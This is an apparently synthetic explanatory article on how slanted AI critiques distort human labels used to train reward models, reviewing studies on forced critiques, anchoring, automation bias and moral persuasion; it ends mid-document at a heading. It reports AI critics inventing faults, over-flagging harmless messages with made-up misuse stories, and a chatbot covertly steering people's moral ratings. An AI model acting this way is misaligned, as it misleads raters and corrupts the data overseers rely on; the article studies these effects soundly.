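# How biased, moralizing or sycophantic AI critiques distort human labels

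## How AI critiques enter human labeling, and when a changed label is a distorted one

Developers of AI assistants pay people, called raters, to label text. The text may be a user's message, an assistant's answer or an account of something somebody did. The label may be a category, such as harmful or harmless, or a score for how wrong the conduct was. Developers then use the labels to train AI models. In some projects, raters first read a critique, which is a language model's comments on the text. This practice, critique-assisted labeling, can improve the labels, but it can also push them in a direction that nothing in the text justifies.

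A language model, the critic, first writes a critique of the item. The rater reads the item and the critique together and gives a label. Developers collect many such labels and use them to train a reward model, which scores answers roughly as the raters would. They then train the assistant to write answers that earn high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model normally learns from only the item and the label, so if the critique moved the label for a poor reason, the reward model is trained on that label with no record of the reason. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that distorted labels affect the reward model and the training after it, although the paper is about changes in the rater's own state during the work.

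Developers show raters AI critiques because raters working alone miss a lot. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 online participants with web access checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. They checked about 25 sentences an hour, and their verdicts matched the answer key 75.1% of the time. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) explains that such misses matter because a model trained on human evaluations may learn to give answers that look good but contain the errors people overlook. Critiques are therefore useful only if they change some labels, but it is hard to tell a good change from a bad one.

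### OpenAI's experiment with summaries

The research behind OpenAI's post shows both kinds of change at once. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's paid contractors to find faults in short summaries. Each summary answered one question about a longer text, such as what an article says about the reliability of earthquake predictions. The contractors listed as many faults as they could think of, reading only as much of the text as they needed. They also rated each summary from 1 to 7, where 7 was perfect.

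The rater worked alone in half of the conditions and saw up to eight AI critiques in the other half. The critiques came from a GPT-3-style language model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on critiques from the same pool of contractors. The researchers removed duplicates, sorted the critiques by the model's estimate of their helpfulness, and showed each estimate beside its critique. The rater could copy a critique into their own list with one click.

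Raters working alone found a fault in 54% of the summaries that the model itself had written, compared with 78% for raters who saw critiques. The mean rating was 5.6 without critiques and 4.9 with them. Most of the faults listed by raters who saw critiques came directly from the critic, and these raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. In an earlier run that varied the number of critiques, raters listed 0.74 faults per summary with none, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, and spent about six minutes in each condition.

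The critic's prompt asked whether there was anything to criticize and, if so, for one criticism, but the researchers filled in the "yes" themselves. The result was a forced critique, one that the critic had to produce even when the item had no fault. This requirement can by itself tilt a critic toward fault-finding. In a sample from the same project, a summary named three ways of accompanying a Bach motet in one plain sentence. The model gave a low score, 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, for whether the summary had any flaw, but still produced three complaints. They were that the summary should explain the term "a cappella", that it could be a complete sentence, and that it could be clearer in its use of pronouns. The summary was already a complete sentence and contained no pronouns. A rater marked all three complaints as unhelpful.

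Saunders and colleagues tested whether raters who read up to eight critiques would accept some bad ones. They used summaries in which a contractor had deliberately hidden a flaw, then had the same contractor review the faults that other raters listed. Raters with critiques caught the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters without them. The contractor judged 71% of the other listed faults valid when raters had critiques and 73% when they did not.

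The share of listed faults that were valid held steady, but raters with critiques listed more faults, both valid and invalid. Raters working alone listed 0.62 valid faults per summary. If those made up 73% of the list, the whole list averaged 0.62 / 0.73 = 0.85 faults, of which about 0.23 were invalid. With critiques, the same calculation gives 0.96 / 0.71 = 1.35 faults, of which about 0.39 were invalid. Valid faults rose by about 55% and invalid ones by roughly 70%, though the second figure is imprecise because it depends on small differences between rounded numbers.

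About two thirds of the extra faults were valid, so the critiques did add real information on these summaries. But every one of these summaries had a planted flaw. The test does not cover flawless summaries, where any fault a rater lists is invalid. It also does not cover the fall in ratings from 5.6 to 4.9, which happened on the model's own summaries, with no planted flaws and no answer key. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one.

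### What makes a changed label a distorted one

Two items from the published samples show the difference. In one, a person had summarized a story about a man who goes looking for a missing coworker, and had placed both men at a "court". A rater working alone gave the summary 7 out of 7. A rater who saw the critic's comment that the men worked at a golf course gave it a 5. The other item was a summary of the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury. A rater working alone also gave this one a 7, while a rater with critiques gave it a 5 because it left out that the Treasury is the finance department of the island's government. But the question was about what the Treasury does. The critic's own helpfulness score for this comment was 0.17.

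Both ratings fell from 7 to 5, though different people gave the 7s and the 5s, so part of each drop may reflect differences between raters. The golf course is a good reason to mark a summary down, at least a little. The missing description of the Treasury is hardly a reason to lower the rating, and if that comment caused the two-point drop, the rating is distorted.

Label distortion is a change in labels caused by a feature of the critique that gives no good reason for the change, such as a false claim, a trivial complaint presented as a serious one, a grave tone, or the sheer number of comments. A distorted label can still be correct. For example, a rater might mark a dangerous answer as harmful only because the critique sounded stern, but an equally stern critique of a harmless answer would lead the same rater to mislabel it. A rater who overlooked a threat and changed the label to harmful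 after reading a critique that quoted it has not been misled, however large the change.

Many wrong labels are ordinary rater mistakes rather than distortions. In another of OpenAI's samples, a rater who had critiques correctly recorded a critical error but still gave the summary 7 out of 7. The summary said soldiers took away a girl's mother, when in the text they took her father. Such mistakes make some labels too harsh and others too kind, so over many labels they largely cancel. Saunders and colleagues likewise say that occasional carelessness would not affect accuracy with unlimited training data.

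If a critic makes raters slightly harsher on the same kind of item every time, this directional error does not cancel out, and collecting more labels only gives the reward model a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Pooling several raters' votes has the same limit. When Jain and colleagues took the majority verdict on each sentence, from about five and a half ratings on average, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.6%. Some of the remaining error is surely random scatter, but some is probably error that the raters share, which voting cannot remove.

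When the correct answers are known, researchers can see whether raters follow an assistant into error. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker and showed its output to raters on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. When the verdict was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict reached 86% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters, who reached 61.5%. The two effects roughly offset each other, so average accuracy did not significantly improve even though the assistant changed many labels.

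Agreement between raters doesn't rule out distortion either. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), 18 annotators divided videos into segments, starting from a model's draft, and their segments became more alike. The paper describes this as convergence on clearer boundaries with no drift in meaning, which may well be right for video. But people who start from the same draft, or read the same critique, will tend to agree more whether or not that draft or critique is good. A critic can make a set of labels less scattered while biasing them in one direction, and a team that monitors only agreement will see an improvement.

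### Stricter raters and better raters

A rise in the number of faults that raters find can mean that they have become better at telling good items from bad. It can also mean that they have become stricter about everything. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies it to people who work with a decision aid. Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to distinguish signal from noise. The response criterion is the threshold at which the person is ready to report a signal. In labeling for harm, the signal is a harmful item. In the simplest version of the theory

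d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of harmful items that raters flag, F is the share of harmless items that they flag, and z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve.

Suppose that raters working alone flag 70% of harmful items and 20% of harmless ones, for a d′ of about 1.4. With critiques, they flag 84% of harmful items and 35% of harmless ones. Their d′ is still about 1.4, so they are no better at telling the two apart. This is a threshold shift, in which raters only become stricter or more lenient across the board. If they had flagged 84% of harmful items and still only 20% of harmless ones, d′ would have risen to about 1.8, and they would have learned something about the items from the critiques.

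Testing the critiques on harmful items alone will show the same gain in both cases, from 70% to 84%. OpenAI's test with hidden flaws has this design, so its validity judgments matter more than the rise from 27% to 45%.

Research on misinformation has encountered the same problem with human learners. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* cites recent findings that training people to resist misinformation may make them more likely to judge any statement false. The online game Bad News is one such training tool. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* warns that, with a certain mix of true and false posts, the game could appear to work only because players' overall willingness to believe had changed. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, tested the game on Indian news headlines and found no evidence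 that players got better at telling true from fake.

A threshold shift is sometimes correct. In signal detection theory, the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, and raters who were too lenient for the purpose should become stricter. A developer of a children's app and a developer of a tool for crime novelists will reasonably want different thresholds. But the people who set the labeling policy should make that choice. If raters grow stricter only because the critic's comments are always grave, the labels of all the borderline items change without anyone having decided that they should.

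### Labels without an answer key

All of this is easier to apply to facts than to morals. Even for facts, the answer key can be wrong: the one Jain and colleagues used consisted of labels from high-quality human raters. There is no such key for whether it was wrong to read a partner's messages, or whether a joke about a disaster is harmful. Langer, Baum and Schlicker, who use signal detection theory to study human oversight of AI systems, call its use for inaccuracies straightforward, but for unfairness somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. Harm and wrongness need the same choice. Saunders and colleagues warned that critiques may not make sense as a training signal for subjective tasks, where raters' preferences differ and every answer may be open to criticism.

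The most common standard is the unassisted label, which a comparable rater gives to the same item without seeing a critique. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) applies this standard to AI suggestions in subjective labeling tasks, taking the labels of a control group that saw no suggestions as the "crowd truth". If raters are randomly assigned to see critiques or not, any systematic difference between the groups must come from the critiques. But the standard assumes that unassisted raters are right, and developers introduced the critic because they doubted that. It would count the assisted raters in OpenAI's experiment as wrong whenever they caught a hidden flaw that unassisted raters missed.

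A panel of unassisted raters gives steadier labels than a single rater. Saunders and colleagues used five unassisted raters as a stand-in for the truth on a different task, in which raters compared answers. By that measure, critiques written by humans made single raters significantly more accurate, while the model's critiques brought only small improvements, within the noise. Unassisted raters also change over time. In the fact-checking study, their accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% as the pool gained practice, so anyone comparing assisted labels with earlier unassisted ones could mistake the effect of experience for an effect of the critic.

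An alternative is to use considered judgments, which are what people conclude when they have more time, more information and perhaps a chance to argue it out. These come closer to what most people mean by a right answer in ethics. But they are expensive, so a project can afford them for only a small sample, and extra effort does not guarantee a better verdict. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had participants use the web to research claims made by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The participants became more confident in the model's answers, including the incorrect ones.

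A developer can instead write a policy that defines what counts as harmful and judge labels against it. A critique that cites the relevant rule then gives the rater a reason that others can check. But every policy leaves gaps for raters to fill, and the policy may be too strict. If it is, a critic that exaggerates harm will look accurate.

Many questions about distortion can be answered without knowing the correct label. For example, a developer can show one group of raters a plain critique and another group the same critique with a sentence of reproach added. If the second group labels more harshly, the reproach caused the change, and because it added no fact about the item, the change is a distortion. The developer still would not know which label to keep.

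A critic has a tilt when it errs in one direction more than in the other. An over-flagging critic calls harmless content harmful, for example by labeling a complaint about a bad boss a threat of violence. A moralizing critic adds reproach, warnings or duties that the facts do not call for, and it can do so even when it gets every fact right. A sycophantic critic shifts its verdict or its emphasis toward what the rater already seems to think. The first two mostly push raters toward severity, which a comparison of averages can detect. Sycophancy pushes strict and lenient raters in opposite directions, so the average over all raters may not change.

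## Why a critique changes a rater's judgment

A slanted critique distorts labels only if it sways raters. A typical critique gives them a verdict and some reasons, stresses certain facts over others, and often suggests a label they can accept with one click. Psychologists and economists have tested these parts separately, mostly outside labeling projects, using trolley problems, student grades and emissions tables. Not all of their results carry over to labeling for harm, but they suggest that people can follow an AI system for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its arguments.

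### A verdict without reasons

A critique may change a rater's judgment because its arguments are persuasive. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this explanation in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They used the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Online participants read a question about sacrificing one life to save five, followed by ChatGPT's answer. The answers dated from December 2022, when ChatGPT still took sides on this question, sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

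About half of the participants read the recommendation with ChatGPT's argument for it, and the rest read the recommendation alone. The researchers also either named ChatGPT as the source or attributed the advice to a moral advisor without mentioning ChatGPT. Participants then said whether pushing the stranger was the right thing to do. The analysis covers the 1,269 people who could afterwards identify both the advisor and the advice.

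| Source and form of the advice | Approved of pushing when advised to push | Approved of pushing when advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 percentage points when the advice came with an argument from ChatGPT and 54 points when it came without one. The researchers detected no added effect from the argument, and a rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that it could hardly have added more than two or three points.

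On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with an argument (3.95) than without one (3.29), but they followed it no more often. Those who followed the advice also found it more plausible when it came from ChatGPT than when the same words came from a moral advisor, although they granted ChatGPT less moral authority. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people follow advice to escape a painful choice between two bad options, and look for a justification afterwards. If they can't point to the advisor's authority, they justify their choice by calling the advice plausible.

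The researchers did not measure how hard participants found the choice or whether the advice made it easier, so the relief is an inference. But if this explanation is right, asking raters whether a critique convinced them is a poor test of its quality, since some will find it convincing only because they followed it.

A single dilemma can't show how strong the effect is in ordinary labeling. Krügel and colleagues chose this one because advice had moved people surprisingly far on it in earlier research. They also dropped participants who could not recall the advice, and those people were probably the least affected by it. Because no group judged the dilemma without advice, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the advice to push the stranger. Most of it probably did, since most people in other studies oppose pushing him.

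An argument about the dilemma can also add very little, because everybody already has all the facts and the reasons on each side are familiar. A critique of a long message, however, can point out a threat in the fifth paragraph that the rater missed.

Reasons do seem to matter when a question has a factual answer. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues studied 257 medical students who made diagnoses with AI advice. Explanations raised their accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. The explanations apparently made the advice more persuasive without helping students tell good advice from bad. A critic's reasons may therefore influence raters more on a factual question, such as whether a message contains a real threat, than on a moral one, such as whether a tasteless joke is wrong.

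### Emphasis in a conversation

A critic can also change a rater's judgment by choosing which considerations to raise. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people through the University of Hong Kong and had them rate the wrongness of eight short scenarios from 1 to 9. In one, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. In another, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor work.

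After each rating, the participant talked for five minutes with a chatbot built on ByteDance's language model Doubao. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the rating, and for the other four it made small talk. The participant then rated the scenario again, and 47 of the 53 participants rated the scenarios a third time about two weeks later.

The persuading chatbot received the participant's first rating. If the rating was below 5, its instructions were to stress foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and the duties that come with a role. If it was above 5, the chatbot was to bring up motives, the pressure of the situation and the chance of repairing the damage. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It had to persuade through questions and comparisons, without ever revealing which direction it was pushing. A critic could use the same methods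 without making a false statement, and it would be hard to catch because each of its comments could be fair on its own.

When the chatbot pushed for severity, the mean rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. When it pushed for leniency, the mean fell from 7.49 to 7.10, and then to 6.97. After small talk, the mean stayed at 5.40. These figures come from only 26 people, because the others who completed the follow-up had not rated any of the relevant scenarios below 5. Among all 47, the initial fall toward leniency was a little larger, from 7.48 to 6.98.

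The chatbot almost always pushed toward the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to move there anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. Someone who gives a scenario a 2 has probably chosen a somewhat lower number than they usually would, so their next rating is likely to be higher. First ratings in the experiment averaged about 6, so the low ratings were about three points from the average and the high ones only about one and a half. Regression alone would therefore produce a larger rise than fall, which matches the results. The steady mean after small talk doesn't rule this out, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones would cancel out.

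Teng and colleagues answer this in their supplement by splitting the small-talk scenarios into those participants first rated above 5 and those they first rated below 5. Ratings in neither group changed over the five minutes, while ratings under persuasion did. The difference between small talk and persuasion was statistically significant for shifts toward severity (p = 0.008) and only just significant for shifts toward leniency (p = 0.045).

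This is a fairly good answer for the immediate shift, but some of that shift may come from five minutes of thinking about the scenario rather than from the chatbot's steering. People can remember a number they gave five minutes ago, and a chat about pets gives them no reason to reconsider it. A neutral discussion of the same scenario would have been a better comparison.

The evidence that the shifts lasted is weaker. At the two-week follow-up, small-talk ratings that had started above 5 had fallen significantly without any persuasion. Teng and colleagues stress that the persuaded ratings held steady over the same period, but the relevant measure is the total change from the first rating to the last. They report no test comparing that change with the change in small-talk ratings split by starting point, which may have caught up. Their overall persuasion score was still significantly higher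 for the persuaded scenarios after two weeks (p = 0.043). For those scenarios, however, the score counts a move in the chatbot's direction as success, whether up or down, while for the small-talk scenarios rises and falls offset each other. Regression to the mean would therefore raise the score for the persuaded scenarios and largely cancel out in the small-talk score.

For a labeling project, an immediate shift in judgment matters more than a lasting one, because raters give their label within minutes of reading the critique. If the shift lasted, raters who had worked with a biased critic would carry that bias into their later unassisted labels, and a team that used those labels as its standard would underestimate the distortion.

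Participants rated the persuading chatbot and the small-talk chatbot as about equally likable and convincing. The researchers infer that people did not notice the attempt to influence them, but the paper does not report asking them directly. Ratings of how much punishment the person deserved changed only slightly and inconsistently, perhaps because the chatbot's instructions concerned only wrongness.

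### Anchoring on a suggested label

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A critique that comes with a proposed label gives the rater an anchor. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* tested with 410 annotators how much suggested labels change subjective labeling. Its main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

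One group saw no suggestions. A second group saw a list of tags that GPT-4 had proposed, a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth saw the tags already highlighted on the form. Without suggestions, the majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's tags. With suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on the display. Disclosing that the tags came from AI evidently did little to reduce their influence. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five annotators chose rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% with highlighted tags.

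The changes were large enough to alter what a reader would conclude from the data. Unassisted annotators found four excerpts in which people based their vaccine decision on data, while those who saw the list of tags found 19.

Seeing the models' suggestions also made the models appear more accurate. The researchers used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who worked unassisted, and the same output scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79. A team that checks an over-flagging critic against labels from raters who have read its critiques will run into this problem and may conclude that the critic is accurate.

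Adding a second AI model may not help much. The researchers scored Llama's labels against GPT-4's and got 0.62, so the two models' labels agreed with each other more than either set agreed with those of unassisted people. If two critics have the same bias, the second will tend to confirm the first one's mistakes.

Some of the shift may have been improvement. With 20 labels for each excerpt, annotators working alone probably overlook some that apply, and a suggestion reminds them. The experiment had no group that saw deliberately wrong labels, so it can't distinguish the effect of useful reminders from anchoring. Annotators with suggestions generally felt more confident and thought they understood the material better, but they did no better on the comprehension questions. Those questions were easy, though, and tested only a basic grasp of the task.

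### Effort and attitudes to AI

People can evidently stay close to a suggestion even when it doesn't save them time. These annotators spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of effort more directly by making it more work for some participants to disagree. The 2,784 participants looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value supposedly extracted by an AI system, and had to decide whether the value was correct. The researchers had prepared the values by hand, so they controlled which ones were wrong. Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected one, while the other half only had to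 mark it as incorrect.

Participants who had to supply corrections rejected fewer values, both incorrect and correct. Accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in the regression analysis. In signal detection terms, having to supply corrections mainly raised the threshold for rejecting a value.

Labeling forms often make one answer easier to give than another, as OpenAI's did by letting raters copy critiques with one click. If a form requires a written reason for overruling the critic but not for agreeing, raters will probably overrule it less often. When the critic flags too much, overruling it less often leaves more harmless items marked as harmful.

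Attitudes to AI also predicted how people performed. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had filled in a survey about AI and automation. Those with a favorable view accepted more of the wrong values, an example of automation bias, or over-reliance on automated advice. Skeptics were more accurate overall. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those with favorable views, which suggests that an ordinary pool of online workers tends to trust AI.

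Skeptics' advantage as raters may depend on how often the critic is wrong. Four of the seven values that counted toward the results were wrong, a much higher error rate than any useful critic would have. Skeptics also rejected more of the correct values, so with a critic that is right nine times out of ten, they could easily do worse than less skeptical raters.

Two plausible remedies had no measurable effect. One was a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants. The other was an early warning, in which the first three values that some participants saw were all wrong. These participants did not become noticeably more careful, although earlier research on algorithm aversion had found that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But Beck and colleagues mention no feedback on those first tables, so participants who missed the errors would not have learned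 from them.

How often participants caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of typing mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Checking a critique against a harm policy is more like catching this last type of error. A rater can easily see that a critic has misquoted a message, but will find it harder to see that the critic has misapplied the definition of harassment.

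### Harsh advice and lenient advice

A critic biased toward severity would be no more dangerous than one biased toward leniency if raters corrected both kinds of error equally well. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) compared the two kinds with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, already marked as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10.

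The proposed grade was always wrong. In the harsh version, the work had four correct answers and deserved an 8. In the lenient version, it had only one and deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the proposed grade came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system. Each teacher then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the deserved one.

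Teachers shown the harsh grade ended up an average of 1.38 points away from it when they thought it came from a colleague and 1.58 points away when they thought it came from an algorithm. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the average gap for the colleague. With the lenient grade, the average gaps were 1.93 points for the colleague and 1.81 for the algorithm, and the adjusted difference was −0.11.

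The confidence interval for the lenient result runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so it doesn't exclude an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. An analysis of both versions together is better evidence that direction matters, because the algorithm label widened the gap significantly more when the grade was harsh than when it was lenient.

Teachers corrected a harsh error less when they believed an algorithm had made it. This does not mean that harsh errors survive better than lenient ones, because the lenient grade left the larger gap under both labels. Teachers may be reluctant to give a 2 whatever grade is proposed, but the experiment can't show this because no group graded the work without a proposal.

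Goulas and colleagues think that people may take harshness as a sign of competence. They asked teachers how they saw the grader, and in a statistical analysis, views of the grader's ability and responsibility accounted for most of the effect in the harsh version. The evidence for this explanation is shaky, though the effect itself is better supported. The teachers answered these questions after grading, so their answers may partly justify the grade they had just given, much as people in the footbridge experiment seemed to justify following advice. Teachers also rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to a more competent grader.

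No AI system produced these grades, and they came without reasons, so a written critique could have a stronger or weaker effect. Still, many teachers did not reach the deserved grade even though it was easy to work out from the marked answers, which people who label text for harm don't have. The difference between algorithm and colleague was largest among humanities teachers, at 0.53 points, and was small and not statistically significant among science and mathematics teachers. That would fit the idea that people rely more on AI when the criteria are vague, but Goulas and colleagues urge caution about comparisons between subgroups.

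If the result carries over to labeling, an AI critic that exaggerates harm would meet less resistance than a human reviewer who made the same mistakes. The effect would probably be modest, since the algorithm label made a difference of less than a third of a point on the ten-point scale.

### When people give AI too little weight

Other research has found that people don't follow AI enough. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked 1,501 Americans to judge 30 statements each as true or false. Each statement came with an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that it was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so that about 80% of the statements given a probability of 80% were true. Participants could search the web before they answered.

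Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying GPT-4o. When GPT-4o put the probability at 50%, they were right 62% of the time, while following the AI would have been no better than chance. But when GPT-4o put it below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had adopted its answer.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to overconfidence. Participants gave the AI's figure about as much weight as it deserved, but they gave too much weight to what they had found out themselves. 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. In a related experiment, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists also underweight AI predictions.

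The conflict with the other experiments is smaller than it looks, because the studies used different baselines. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* compared people who saw suggestions with people who did not, while the fact-checking study compared people with an ideal reasoner who combines both sources of evidence correctly. People who see a suggestion can move much closer to the AI's answer than people who don't, and still not move as far as the ideal reasoner would.

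Suppose that a statement is equally likely to be true or false before anyone looks into it. A participant then finds evidence that favors "false" by 3 to 1, while the AI has independent evidence that favors "true" by 9 to 1. Under the rules of probability, the two ratios multiply:

odds of "true" = 9 × 1/3 = 3

The odds are 3 to 1, so the right answer is a 75% probability that the statement is true. An overconfident participant treats the evidence for "false" as if it were worth 9 to 1 and gets

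odds of "true" = 9 × 1/9 = 1

which is a probability of 50%. Without the AI, the same participant would have said 10%. The AI has moved this person by 40 percentage points, yet the person has still underweighted it.

Real participants also used the AI's advice and gained from it, but could have gained more. The researchers predicted from their first experiment that people would classify 67.3% of statements correctly without AI help, compared with 73.5% with it. A second experiment confirmed that accuracy was significantly lower without the AI.

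The experiments also differed in which mistakes they could reveal. Every grade that Goulas and colleagues proposed was wrong, and so were most of the scored values in the emissions task. When a suggestion is wrong, ignoring it is correct, so only over-reliance can count as an error. When a calibrated AI is confident, it is usually right, so most errors will come from people who overrule it. The same people could therefore appear to over-rely on AI in one experiment and under-rely on it in the other.

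Differences in the tasks probably account for some of the rest. The fact-checkers reported using outside sources for 64% of the statements, so they usually had their own evidence, which they could overrate. People facing the footbridge dilemma had nothing to look up. The fact-checkers also knew that the AI's probabilities were calibrated and saw the correct answer after each statement, which let them learn how far to trust both the AI and themselves. They saw the AI's confidence as a number rather than just a bare verdict. They also earned 35 cents for each correct answer, but pay alone is a doubtful explanation because the bonus had little effect in the emissions task.

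These experiments suggest that people rely on AI most when they have no firm view of their own and can't check the answer, and too little when they have gathered evidence and feel sure of it. This is a hypothesis, because none of the experiments varied these conditions systematically. Some people may also adopt only the advice that suits them, so they would seem to trust the AI on one item and stubbornly resist it on the next.

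When raters label content for harm, a critique should influence them most on borderline items. A rater who reads an explicit threat or a harmless recipe will probably keep their own view whatever the critic writes. But with a borderline joke, the rater has no strong view, can't look up the answer and usually gets no feedback. These are also the items on which a team is least able to tell whether the critic was right.

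Overconfident people can still let an AI do some of their work. The fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o rated it as certainly true than when GPT-4o gave no verdict either way. Part of this difference may arise because statements that are easy for the model are often easy for people too. But if a confident tone also reduces checking, a critic that states every objection with complete certainty will discourage raters from checking its objections, including the wrong ones.

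The radiologists also treated their own information and the AI's prediction as independent, although the two can rest on the same signs. Raters who read critiques could make the same mistake. A rater who notices the word "kill" in a message and then reads a critique that cites the same word learns very little from the critique. If the rater counts it as a second piece of evidence, they will be too sure that the message is a threat, even if they generally give the critic's opinion less weight than it deserves.

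## Critiques that call harmless content harmful

A critic can call an item harmful without getting a single fact about it wrong. Consider an invented message to an AI assistant: "Which houseplants are poisonous to cats? My sister's cat is coming to stay next week." A rater working alone labels it harmless. Another rater first reads this critique, also invented:

> The user asks which plants are toxic to cats and mentions that they will soon be looking after someone else's cat. A list would let them poison the cat and pass it off as an accident. The user doesn't say they want to keep the cat safe.

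This rater labels the message harmful, although nothing in it suggests that the user wants to hurt the cat.

### How a critic over-flags

A critique can call harmless content harmful because it contains an alarming word, such as "poisonous". In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested eleven language models from 2023 and 2024 on news comments that people had judged benign. Every model flagged comments with offensive words more often than comments without them. But about half of the comments that GPT-4o wrongly flagged contained no offensive words, so such words explain only part of the over-flagging.

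A word as ordinary as "you" can lead an AI model to call a harmless comment toxic. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) reports a test on news comments in which Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same comment with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that most human raters had called non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups.

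Surface cues can also make a text look safer than it is. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave eleven models from 2023 and 2024 two copies of the same answer, one of which opened with an apology. The models should have declared a tie, but most judged the apologetic copy safer, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time.

After reacting to an alarming word, the critic invents a story about misuse. The message about houseplants contains no plan to poison a cat, so the critic has to add one. Wang, Yu and colleagues looked for such additions by asking three models to guess who had written a short comment and in what situation. The models' scenarios leaned more toward debate, conspiracy and politics for comments they had wrongly flagged than for comments they had correctly let pass. Putting a topic cue before a comment also changed how often the models flagged it. The researchers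 treat the scenarios as evidence of what the models associate with toxicity, not as a record of how the models reached their verdicts.

The critique leaves out how unlikely the misuse is. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask about poisonous houseplants wants to poison a cat. The critique points out that the cat belongs to somebody else and will soon be in the user's care. An honest cat-sitter would mention these details at least as often as a poisoner would, so they aren't evidence of bad intent. It also doesn't mean much that the user didn't state a "protective purpose", since few cat-sitters would think they had to.

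If the user had written that a neighbor's cat keeps digging up their flowerbeds, a critique that quoted the sentence would give the rater a real reason to worry. If poisoners were 50 times as likely as other people to mention this, the odds that the user was a poisoner would rise to 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%.

Finally, the critic has to write all this up as a convincing case, which language models do easily. When Wang, Yu and colleagues asked a model to explain why benign comments were toxic, it gave answers that could fit almost anything. According to one answer, the writer of "Can you read?" probably meant to mock somebody's intelligence. This critique was forced, because the researchers had told the model that the comment was toxic, but exaggeration also occurs when a system explains its own flags. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated AI explanations of detected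 hate speech, and their comments included complaints that the explanations overstated the toxicity.

A rater who checks the facts in the houseplant critique can still be misled, because it describes the message accurately. To catch the error, the rater would have to consider what an innocent user would have written, and the critique gives them no reason to.

### The experiment with GPT-3 explanations

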